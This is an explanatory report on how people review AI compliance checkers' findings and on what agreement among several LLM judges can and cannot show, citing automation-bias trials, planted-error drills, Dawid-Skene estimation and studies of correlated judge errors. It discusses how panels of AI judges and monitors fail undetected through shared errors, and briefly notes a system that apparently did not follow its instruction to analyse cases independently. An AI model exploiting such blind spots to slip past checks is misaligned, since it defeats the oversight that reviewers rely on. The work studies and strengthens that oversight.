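When the proposed score was too harsh, the teachers' own scores ended up about 1.4 points from the fair score if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an algorithm's. After adjustment, the AI label increased the remaining error by 22%. When the proposed score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the remaining error was larger with either label, at 1.8 to 1.9 points. Some teachers may have been generous on principle. Even so, an incorrect finding of compliance resembles the lenient score, and removing the word "AI" from the screen would probably not help reviewers correct it.

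The AI label had a clear effect on younger teachers and those confident with technology, but no significant effect on older or less confident teachers. The differences between these groups are uncertain, however. A company's keenest AI users may not be its best reviewers.

Some reviewers are more skeptical of software than of people. In breast screening, a second doctor often checks the first reading. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from an AI rather than a human. The doctors also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because its first readings included more false alarms.

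Harm from automation bias can look negligible in a trial with natural errors, because the AI may make few of them. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's result in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations, and 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, or one for every ten errors shown. A buyer therefore needs to know how often a tool was wrong to interpret a report that it caused little automation bias.

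### Whether reviewer and checker do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The difference was small, at 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g).

This comparison is demanding because a team can do better than an unaided person and still count as a loss. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), which postdates the period covered by the meta-analysis, clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with an AI model, but the model alone scored 87%. A company that requires a human verdict in any case should compare assisted reviewers with unaided ones, while a company considering dropping the review should compare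 assisted reviewers with the checker alone.

More recent studies have had mixed results. In Worledge and colleagues' study, students who used the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results and find errors in the code, a task that resembles auditing. Help from ChatGPT gave teams no measurable advantage, and teams that had it detected fewer major errors.

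The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. A reviewer who reads the checker's verdict before forming an opinion probably loses some of this benefit, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes as the checker.

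### Asking for the reviewer's verdict first

An interface can hide the checker's verdict until the reviewer has entered their own. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. According to Liu and Gao's summary, earlier experiments found that delaying the verdict in this way reduces over-reliance.

In a recent trial, Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's assessment either before or after writing their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% for overall accuracy and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. They were also slightly faster, averaging 631 seconds per case against 688, though that difference was not statistically significant.

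Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial does not settle whether compliance reviewers should commit to a verdict before seeing the AI's. Seeing the AI's answer early helps when the AI is usually better than the physician, as it was in this trial. Committing to a verdict first should help most when the AI is wrong, which the trial was not designed to test.

In the trial, physicians who went first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. A checker should therefore finish its finding before it receives anything from the reviewer, because otherwise agreement between the two is little evidence that either is right.

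People can abandon an answer after seeing an AI's, even when they have already committed to their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI across the study's 25% threshold, which corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Recording a reviewer's verdict before they see the checker's finding at least makes such changes visible in the audit trail. It also gives the company judgements that the checker has not influenced, which it needs to measure the checker's accuracy.

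A reviewer who reaches a verdict before seeing the checker's has to do the whole assessment. At ten minutes each, 1,000 independent verdicts would take 167 hours, which removes most of the reason for having a checker. A company could ask for independent verdicts on a random sample and on the requirements where a missed violation would do the most damage, and show reviewers the checker's verdict immediately for the rest.

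### Explanations and links to evidence

Most checkers give reasons for their verdicts, but medical experiments have had mixed results on whether reasons help a reviewer spot mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that when Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, visual explanations did not remove the harm. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had received a biased answer did no better after seeing the model's full reasoning. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that written reasoning helped physicians correct a model's errors in radiology cases.

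An argument by Fok and Weld (2024) may help explain such results. As Worledge and colleagues summarise it, an explanation is useful if it lets people verify the recommendation against evidence, and much less useful if it only describes how the system reached the recommendation. In the Article 12 example, a reviewer can look up "the system deletes log entries after 90 days (section 6.3)" and compare it with the law. "The logging provisions appear insufficient for full traceability" sounds just as reasoned but gives the reviewer nothing to check.

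The results of Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* fit this argument. They gave people puzzles with an AI's answers, 40% of which were wrong, and measured recovery, the share of wrong AI answers that people replaced with the right one. One set of puzzles had verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test, and the other asked people for the missing panel in a visual pattern.

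| | Recovery | Agreement with correct AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic questions, answer only | 27.5% | 62.5% |
| Logic questions, answer with AI explanation | 47.5% | 89.2% |
| Logic questions, answer with probabilities | 35.0% | 55.0% |
| Visual patterns, answer with AI explanation | 16.2% | 84.2% |
| Visual patterns, answer with probabilities | 37.5% | 75.8% |

On the logic questions, the explanation helped people both to accept right answers and to reject wrong ones. People could check it line by line using only the question. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check, and on the visual task recovery was lowest with the explanation, though the differences were not statistically significant with only 20 people in each group. In a separate experiment on such patterns, showing an explanation after the AI's answer made people more confident but barely changed their accuracy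 (49.8% before and 48.8% after). Reviewers' sense that an explanation helped them is therefore weak evidence that it did.

Direct links to the evidence have helped in legal work. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment with 206 law students in which Nielsen and colleagues (2024) compared AI summaries of legal complaints with AI highlighting in the complaints themselves. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither time nor quality. In Worledge and colleagues' own experiment, the largest gains came on requirements that made students search many pages for a specific fact. Errors about how much was owed when the original lender wrote off the debt fell by 62%. The comparison group had no AI help, though, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the quotations.

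Linked evidence can also mislead reviewers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources. After judging whether each source supported the AI's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

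When a physician was right and the AI wrong, the physician kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing but misleading sources may also have been harder. Overall, supporting sources were still a useful sign. The AI was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for its answer, and 66% of the time when they did not.

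A link like SARA's helps a reviewer see that a quotation is irrelevant, but not that the checker left out a relevant passage. When the checker reports a pass, the reviewer might therefore confirm that the quoted sentence is there and also look for something that contradicts it, such as an exception in an annex.

### Requiring a reason or a pause

A tool can also slow acceptance by requiring a written reason or by disabling the "confirm" button for a few seconds. Designers often suggest these measures, but no experiment seems to have tested either one on its own with reviewers of compliance findings. The closest evidence is on guided reflection, in which the tool asks users a series of questions about the AI's advice. According to *First Impressions* (2026), Li and colleagues found that adding guided reflection to AI explanations reduced over-reliance and made diabetes predictions more accurate.

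A reviewer who is required to give a reason can type "agree with checker" every time without thinking. Asking them to select the sentence in the document that satisfies the requirement would be better, because they can't do that without opening the document. This follows from Fok and Weld's argument, but nobody seems to have tested it in this setting.

A 30-second pause on each of 1,000 findings adds more than eight hours of waiting, most of it on findings that are correct. Pausing on only some findings would take less time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people accept more wrong recommendations when their trust in the AI is high and reject more correct ones when it is low. If that is right, a pause is most useful after a long run of confirmations and may do harm just after the checker has made an obvious mistake.

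### Showing how sure the checker is

The best trial of a displayed accuracy rating so far comes from Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical benchmarks and a rating for each case. The rating, shown as a number and a traffic light, averaged the judgements of three language models from different families.

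The physicians with this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be slight or large. The trial can't show which piece of information helped. The rating came from other models, and a checker's confidence in its own verdict may be less useful, because a model that has misread a law may still report high confidence. When people answered Cohen and colleagues' logic questions, those who saw an AI's probabilities for each possible answer were right 47.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer.

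Giving reviewers a wrong accuracy figure can be worse than giving them none. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports simulated reviews of business briefs in which some reviewers were told that 3% of drafts contained errors when the true rate was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up, and no wrong figures got through. The reviewers seem to have been language models, so humans may react less strongly. Showing reviewers a vendor's accuracy figure is still a risk if the vendor measured it on easier documents. As with Sarkar's judge, a company should calibrate any score on its own files before displaying it.

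### Why rare breaches are easier to miss

People searching for something miss a larger share of it when it is rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and *Counting the Bandages* cites experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) for it. The effect is a concern in luggage screening and radiology because weapons and tumours are rare.

Signal detection theory gives one reason. Suppose a reviewer's ability to tell breaches from compliant items, d′, stays at 2.5 and the reviewer wants to minimize total errors. If p is the prevalence of breaches, the best threshold for objecting lies ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′ above the neutral point. The reviewer should therefore require more evidence before objecting when breaches are rarer. The table shows the results for 1,000 items.

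| Breaches among 1,000 items | Share of breaches missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11% | 53 | 106 |
| 100 | 36% | 15 | 50 |
| 10 | 72% | 1 | 8 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows and makes fewer errors as breaches become rarer, but misses most of the breaches in the last row. Real people probably adjust their threshold less than this ideal reviewer does. In this model, the remedy is to make clear to reviewers that a miss is worse than a false alarm, for instance by not criticising those who raise doubts that turn out to be unfounded. People may also stop searching sooner when the last 50 files were clean, and a lower threshold would not help with that.

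For someone who reviews a checker's findings, the relevant prevalence is the checker's error rate. In the first section's example, half of the 180 flags were wrong, so a reviewer of flags would see errors constantly. Only ten of the 820 passes were wrong, or 1.2%, so a reviewer of passes might confirm 80 in a row before seeing an error. Up to half of the advice was wrong in the trials with planted errors, so those trials may well overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in daily work, where wrong passes are rare.

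Worledge and colleagues' results fit the expected pattern, in which reviewers miss a larger share of rarer defects, but can't prove it. Unaided students found 29 of 32 defects in the date of last payment, a type present in 16% of case reviews. They found only three of six defects in the debt's chain of ownership, a type present in 3%, and students using the assistant did no better on these. But tracing ownership also takes more reasoning, which may explain the lower rate, and six defects is a very small sample. Wolfe and colleagues studied visual search, which is a different task from reading a document for a missing safeguard, so the size of the effect in compliance review is unknown.

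### Planted test cases

A company can measure its reviewers' attention by adding findings it knows are wrong. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose this as a routine exercise for any organisation whose staff rely on AI advice in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024). The proposal resembles the ICO's idea of mystery shopping and the airport practice of inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

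To test a reviewer of a compliance checker's findings, someone could copy a file that meets the six-month minimum for logs in Article 19, change the period to 90 days, and attach the checker's original "fulfilled" verdict. The reviewer should notice that the verdict is now wrong. A second person keeps the list of planted cases and removes them before anyone acts on the results.

A small number of planted cases gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. Few companies can plant 100 cases for each reviewer, so they will usually measure the team's catch rate more precisely than any one person's.

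Planted cases may also sustain attention by making errors less rare. Adding 20 wrong passes to the 820 in the example would raise the share that are wrong from 1.2% to 3.6%. Planted cases also give reviewers feedback, which real misses seldom do because most go unnoticed. None of the trials described here tested whether planted cases keep compliance reviewers alert over months, and Hunter and colleagues present a proposal, not an experiment.

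The main danger in these experiments is overestimating how well reviewers perform. *Counting the Bandages* warns that tests with planted defects can overstate how many real defects reviewers detect. An altered number is usually easier to notice than a missing paragraph or a plausible misreading of the law. The best test cases are probably the checker's own past mistakes, which the audit trail preserves if it keeps the original verdicts.

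### The price of more careful review

Careful review can take less time with AI assistance. Worledge and colleagues' assistant saved 12.8 seconds per requirement while accuracy improved, because finding a passage takes longer than checking one. Work can take longer when AI adds material to consider. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, physicians who used GPT-4 for treatment decisions gave better answers but took longer than those without it.

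Skipping checks can take more time than it saves. In *Counting the Bandages*, the reviewers who believed in the 3% error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft. In the scenario, each wrong figure that got through took 600 minutes to correct, and 22.5% of the briefs had one, so corrections took an average of 135 minutes per brief. Skipping checks would have saved time overall only if correcting an error took less than about 95 minutes.

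The experiments provide little evidence about fatigue. The longest session, in the study by Worledge and colleagues, lasted four hours including training, and none of the experiments followed reviewers through weeks of similar files. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave in to wrong advice at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure, but when they did give in, their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

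Reviewers also reject good advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physician was wrong and the AI right in 171 cases, and in 61 of them the physician did not adopt the correct answer. Physicians who saw no supporting source failed to adopt it in 33 of 50 cases. A checker that gives a correct verdict with a poor citation may therefore be much less useful.

Experienced auditors can be especially hard to persuade. *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes two experiments at Dutch audit firms and training events. Auditors who had just written about their weakest professional skill were more likely to heavily discount good advice that drew on AI. Those who had written about their strongest skills gave it more weight. The researchers think auditors who feel unskilled with AI become defensive, and suggest that firms speak of "skill building"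 instead of "upskilling". Training that only warns reviewers about automation bias could add to this reluctance, so it should also include cases in which the checker was right and the reviewer was wrong.

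## What agreement between checkers shows when the right answer is unknown

Agreement between two checkers can support the conclusion that both are right, but only with an assumption about how they fail, and their verdicts alone can't show whether that assumption holds. Relying on agreement is tempting because a second checker costs very little, while independent expert verdicts are slow and expensive to obtain.

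### One checker, then two

A single checker's verdicts give only the share of items it flags. That share equals p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp), where the prevalence p, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp are all unknown. The checker in the first section flags 18% of items because 10% are breaches and it is right nine times out of ten on both breaches and compliant items. A perfect checker would also flag 18% if 18% of the items were breaches, and a program could flag 18% of items at random. Running the checker on 100,000 items instead of 1,000 would measure the 18% more precisely but would not distinguish between these cases. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, make the same point about human annotators, whose answers reflect both their own errors and the true share of positive cases.

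Suppose a second checker reads the same items and gives the same yes-or-no verdict on 82% of them. Assume both are right with the same probability a and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a² + (1 − a)² = 0.82, and a is either 0.9 or 0.1. If the checkers do better than chance, each is right 90% of the time.

Suppose instead that the checkers' errors are not independent, and that both are wrong on 31% of items and each is wrong alone on a further 9%. Both are then right on 51%, so they agree on 51% + 31% = 82% of items, as before, but each is right on only 60%. Someone who sees only the two lists of verdicts cannot tell this case from the one with 90% accuracy.

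The difference comes from how strongly the checkers' errors are correlated. If each checker has an error rate e and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong on a share e² + r × e(1 − e) of items. With an error rate of 40%, both would be wrong on 16% of items if their errors were independent. The 31% in the example requires a correlation of 0.625.

Compliance checkers can make the same mistake for many reasons. Two models may both confuse Article 12, on the ability to keep logs, with Article 19, on how long to keep them. They may also both miss the annex on drift detection because the same search engine selected the passages they read.

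Disagreement is more informative than agreement. When two yes-or-no verdicts differ, exactly one is wrong, so if two checkers disagree on 18% of items, their error rates must average at least 9%. Agreement on the other 82% doesn't show that the checkers are accurate, because both could be wrong on all of those items. Their error rates could therefore average as much as 91%, counting the one wrong verdict in each disagreement.

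*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks whether any possible answer key would let all the judges meet it, given how often they agree and disagree. The alarm goes off only if none would, so there are no false alarms: at least one judge must be below the minimum. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) applies such an alarm to graders who compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and could choose either answer or a tie. Their disagreements proved that at least one grader was right no more than about 46% of the time on at least one of the three options. The method cannot show that graders who agree are wrong.

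It also assumes that each item has one right verdict. The disagreements among legal experts suggest that "appropriate" traceability in Article 12 might support two readings. If it does, two checkers can differ without either being clearly wrong.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method for estimating raters' accuracy when the correct answers are unknown dates from 1979. According to *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (2013), the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene developed it to study why clinicians give different diagnoses from the same medical chart. For yes-or-no verdicts, it estimates the prevalence of breaches, each rater's sensitivity and specificity, and the probability that each item is a breach. With more than two possible verdicts, it replaces sensitivity and specificity with a table for each rater, which gives the probability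 of each verdict for each true answer.

The calculation goes round in a loop:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Use the provisional answers to calculate the prevalence and each checker's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability that each item is a breach.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method improves on a majority vote in step 3. Suppose 10% of items are breaches and three checkers each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Before any verdict, the odds of a breach are 1 to 9. A flag is nine times as likely for a breach as for a compliant item, so each flag multiplies the odds by nine and each pass divides them by nine. Two flags and a pass bring the odds to 1 to 1, so the item is as likely to be compliant as not, even though the majority flagged it. Three flags bring the odds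 to 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the checkers' errors are independent given the true answer. Among real breaches, one checker's miss must not make another's more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this independence the model's key assumption.

Counting knowns and unknowns suggests why three checkers can be enough. Two checkers produce four patterns of verdicts but only three independent numbers, because the shares of the patterns add up to 100%. The five unknowns are the prevalence and two error rates per checker. Three checkers produce eight patterns, which give seven independent numbers, and there are also seven unknowns. Equal counts do not prove that a solution is unique. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix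 Factorization* (2021) notes that the 1979 method came without a proof of uniqueness. Later researchers supplied one based on the joint answers of three raters.

The arithmetic is simple if each checker is equally accurate on breaches and compliant items. Let a be the share of items a checker gets right, and let its score be x = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a checker that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If two checkers with scores x₁ and x₂ make independent errors and agree on a share A of items, then 2A − 1 = x₁x₂. Suppose checkers 1 and 2 agree on 82% of items, and checker 3 agrees with each of them on 74%. Then x₁x₂ = 0.64, while x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ are both 0.48. Therefore x₁² = (x₁x₂)(x₁x₃)/(x₂x₃) = 0.64, so x₁ = 0.8 and checker 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 90% for checker 2 and 80% for checker 3.

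Equal accuracy, which the two-checker example assumed, follows from the data here. The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which every checker is worse than chance. That solution must be ruled out, for example by assuming that a particular checker is better than chance.

### How shared errors mislead it

If the checkers share errors, adding a third may not help. The table shows three checkers in two cases. In both cases, all three agree on 73% of items, each dissents alone on 9%, and any two agree on 82%.

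| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 42% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 31% |
| One dissents and is wrong | 24.3% | 27% |
| One dissents and is right | 2.7% | 0% |
| Accuracy of each checker | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 97.2% | 69% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.1% | 42% |

The counts of flags and passes can also be identical, so the Dawid-Skene method would report 90% accuracy for every checker in both cases. The method infers a hidden answer that explains why the checkers agree. If they all misread the 90-day rule, it treats the misreading as the correct answer and rates them as accurate. Adding more checkers with the same misreading makes the estimate look more certain without making it more accurate.

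The same problem arises when judges give numerical scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that the scores and the disagreement between them are not enough to identify an error all the judges share without an outside reference or some further assumption. Averaging the scores removes each judge's quirks but not the shared error, so a panel can show little disagreement and still be badly wrong.

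### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers can measure how often real language models fail together only where they know the right answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three datasets of 1,000 items. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct.

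Kohli summarises the panel's independence as a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers. The number of effective votes equals k when the judges are independent (φ = 0) and falls to 1 when they always err together (φ = 1). On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges, compared with 2.35 on SNLI and 2.48 on AlphaNLI. At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

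All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently.

Part of this may be due to the datasets more than the judges. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the 100 people disagreed, and the most common label on those items is not always the only defensible one. On items that every judge got wrong, over half of the errors came from answering "contradiction" too readily, so the models may have applied a broader definition of contradiction than the human labellers did. But the simulation accounted for item difficulty, and even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth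 only 2.67 votes. The cause matters little to a compliance team, because models that share an unusual reading of a rule will confirm each other's findings.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the exercise with 32 models, many of them newer, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The larger panel was worth no more votes than the smaller one.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Average judge | Best judge | Majority of 32 |
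|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 1.97 | 66.0% | 72.0% | 68.6% |
| SNLI | 2.23 | 81.2% | 85.3% | 86.5% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.00 | 90.6% | 93.5% | 93.0% |

The majority beat the best single judge only on SNLI. That comparison understates the panel's value, because a company without correct answers does not know which judge is best. Grok 4.6 was the least accurate of the 32 models on MNLI but the most accurate on AlphaNLI. The majority was 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the average judge. A panel is therefore a reasonable protection against picking a poor model, as long as the company does not count 32 matching verdicts as 32 separate pieces of evidence.

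The number of effective votes also depends on what the votes are used for. Li and colleagues estimated that the 32 models matched the full spread of human answers as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would.

A majority vote can also be much less accurate than the best single voter. In *STRIVE* (2026), a test of how well language models judge plausibility, the majority vote of five weaker evaluators was right on 33% of 30 items, while the best of them alone was right on 47%. Six stronger evaluators also lost accuracy by voting.

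Choosing a second checker from another company gives only limited protection against shared errors. Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.39 between models from different developers and 0.44 between models from the same one. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was a Claude model and a Gemini model, which come from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Changing families had little effect because about half of the shared errors came from the e²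 term in the formula for two checkers, and that term depends only on accuracy.

Even a different kind of judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models from two vendors and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. Possible causes include overly literal reading, conventions that the grading instructions left unstated, and disagreement among the human raters, but the paper's data can't separate them.

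Kohli also tried to improve the result with other ways of counting votes. The Dawid-Skene method scored lower than a plain majority vote on MNLI (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly higher on AlphaNLI (89.5% against 88.7%). Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more correlated and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

Li and colleagues had more success by changing the members of small panels. Starting with the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced two with weaker judges whose answers differed more. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the panel's diversity increased by at least a quarter. However, they chose and tested the panels on the same items, and they needed the correct answers to choose them. Calculating φ, the correlation between judges' errors, also requires knowing which verdicts are wrong.

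Agreement is still useful for deciding what to read first. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) introduces a risk score for individual panel verdicts that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. The score rises when the panel is undecided, when a judge's confidence does not match what the other judges' answers would predict, and when swapping the order of the options or rewording the criteria changes the verdicts. On multiple-choice exam questions, the panel was wrong on 23.0% of all items but only 6.2% of the half that the score rated safest. In a comparison of chatbot answers, the error rate was 34.3% for all items and 19.5% for the safest half.

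Reviewers can use the score to decide which verdicts to read first, but they can't use it to determine the error rate among the verdicts they leave unread. Ba and colleagues could calculate the figures of 6.2% and 19.5% only because their test data had correct answers. Mistakes that every judge makes with confidence will also tend to come last in the reading order.

### Running one model several times

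A company with a single checker can run it repeatedly on the same item and count how often the item passes. If the runs were independent given the true answer, three per item would be enough to estimate the checker's error rates, just as three checkers can be. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with seven open models. Each model judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times with each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgements in total.

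The runs were far from independent. On the half of the benchmark material with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two runs on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and ten runs were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A model that gets an item wrong usually gets it wrong every time. Calculations that assumed independence underestimated the errors in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and difficulty, by a median of 31 percentage points for the two error rates added together (wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected).

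Zhang and Martinez replace independence with a weaker assumption. Each item has its own probability that the model will accept it, drawn from one beta distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones. These distributions can be bell-shaped, skewed or U-shaped. A single extra parameter, the correlation between runs, describes how widely the probabilities vary.

Four runs per item are not enough to identify the error rates when the correlation is unknown. Zhang and Martinez give an example in which half of the answers are right, and the model accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Four runs would produce exactly the same counts if only a quarter of the answers were right, the model accepted 38% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones, and the correlation were higher. The counts for the two cases differ once a fifth run is added. Five or more runs identify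 the error rates for almost all parameter values, provided that the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones and that the assumed curves are correct.

If a checker wrongly returns "not fulfilled" in all ten runs on the logs, the counts look the same as they would for a real breach. The method estimates how many such items are errors from the items on which the runs disagree, and this estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curves.

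When both methods were tested against human labels on the evenly split material, the improved method's 95% intervals contained the true rate of wrongly accepted answers in 90% of cases, while the independence model's intervals never did. But the improved intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average. An interval that wide, such as 5% to 58% of breaches missed, reflects the uncertainty but does little to help a company decide whether to use the checker.

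On the harder questions, with no reference answer to consult, all seven models also failed the requirement that they accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Without labels, the method then ranked the items in the wrong direction, with no sign of the error. A compliance checker that interprets an unsettled article usually has no reference answer either. The models in this test had at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may well meet the requirement on the same questions.

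### Contradiction tests

Another approach is to ask a checker about a statement and its opposite in separate runs. If it accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", a reviewer can tell that it made an error without knowing which statement is false. Gorbett and colleagues extend this to two models. If each model accepts both statements, both have accepted the false one, so they share at least one error.

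They illustrate the test's limits with 100 such pairs. Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The test proves an error rate of at least 6%. In the other four pairs, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so their answers are consistent and the test can't distinguish them from correct answers.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further analysis of unlabelled verdicts can raise this minimum without an assumption about which statements are true. The only guaranteed maximum is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same statement. In practice this is most pairs, so the test cannot rule out that everything the two models agree on is false.

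Among the models' written answers, the test at first seemed to catch 71% to 98% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from models that said yes to almost anything and so often contradicted themselves. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the test caught 30% to 78%. On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models jointly accepted were false, but the test could prove only 2% to 11% of them false. The more consistently a checker answers, the fewer of its errors the test will find.

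In compliance work, the pairs need careful wording. "The documentation shows that logs are kept for at least six months" and "The documentation shows that logs are deleted within six months" are both false if the documentation does not mention a period. Both can be true if section 6.3 gives 90 days and an annex gives a year, and a checker that accepted both would then be right. A proper pair would match the first statement with "The documentation does not show that logs are kept for at least six months." Even a proper pair would not reveal the misreading of Article 12, because a checker that misreads the article as setting a retention period will do so in both versions.

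### When checks without labels are informative

Two checkers can be enough to estimate error rates if a company has two groups of items with different shares of breaches. Hanada and Futami use this result, which Hui and Walter published in 1980 for medical tests. In each group, the company counts how often the first checker flags, how often the second does and how often both do. That gives six numbers for six unknowns: the two error rates of each checker and the share of breaches in each group.

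First and final drafts of technical documentation might serve as the two groups, since writers fix some breaches in between. However, the method requires each checker to have the same error rates in both groups, and the breaches left in final drafts are probably harder to spot. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns about a similar problem with LLM judges of AI agents. A judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so a company can't generally assume that rates measured on one agent apply to another.

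The table sets out what each check can provide and what has to be true for it to work.

| Check | What it can provide | Assumption | How it may fail in compliance work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two checkers | A minimum for their average error | Each item has one right verdict | The law supports two readings |
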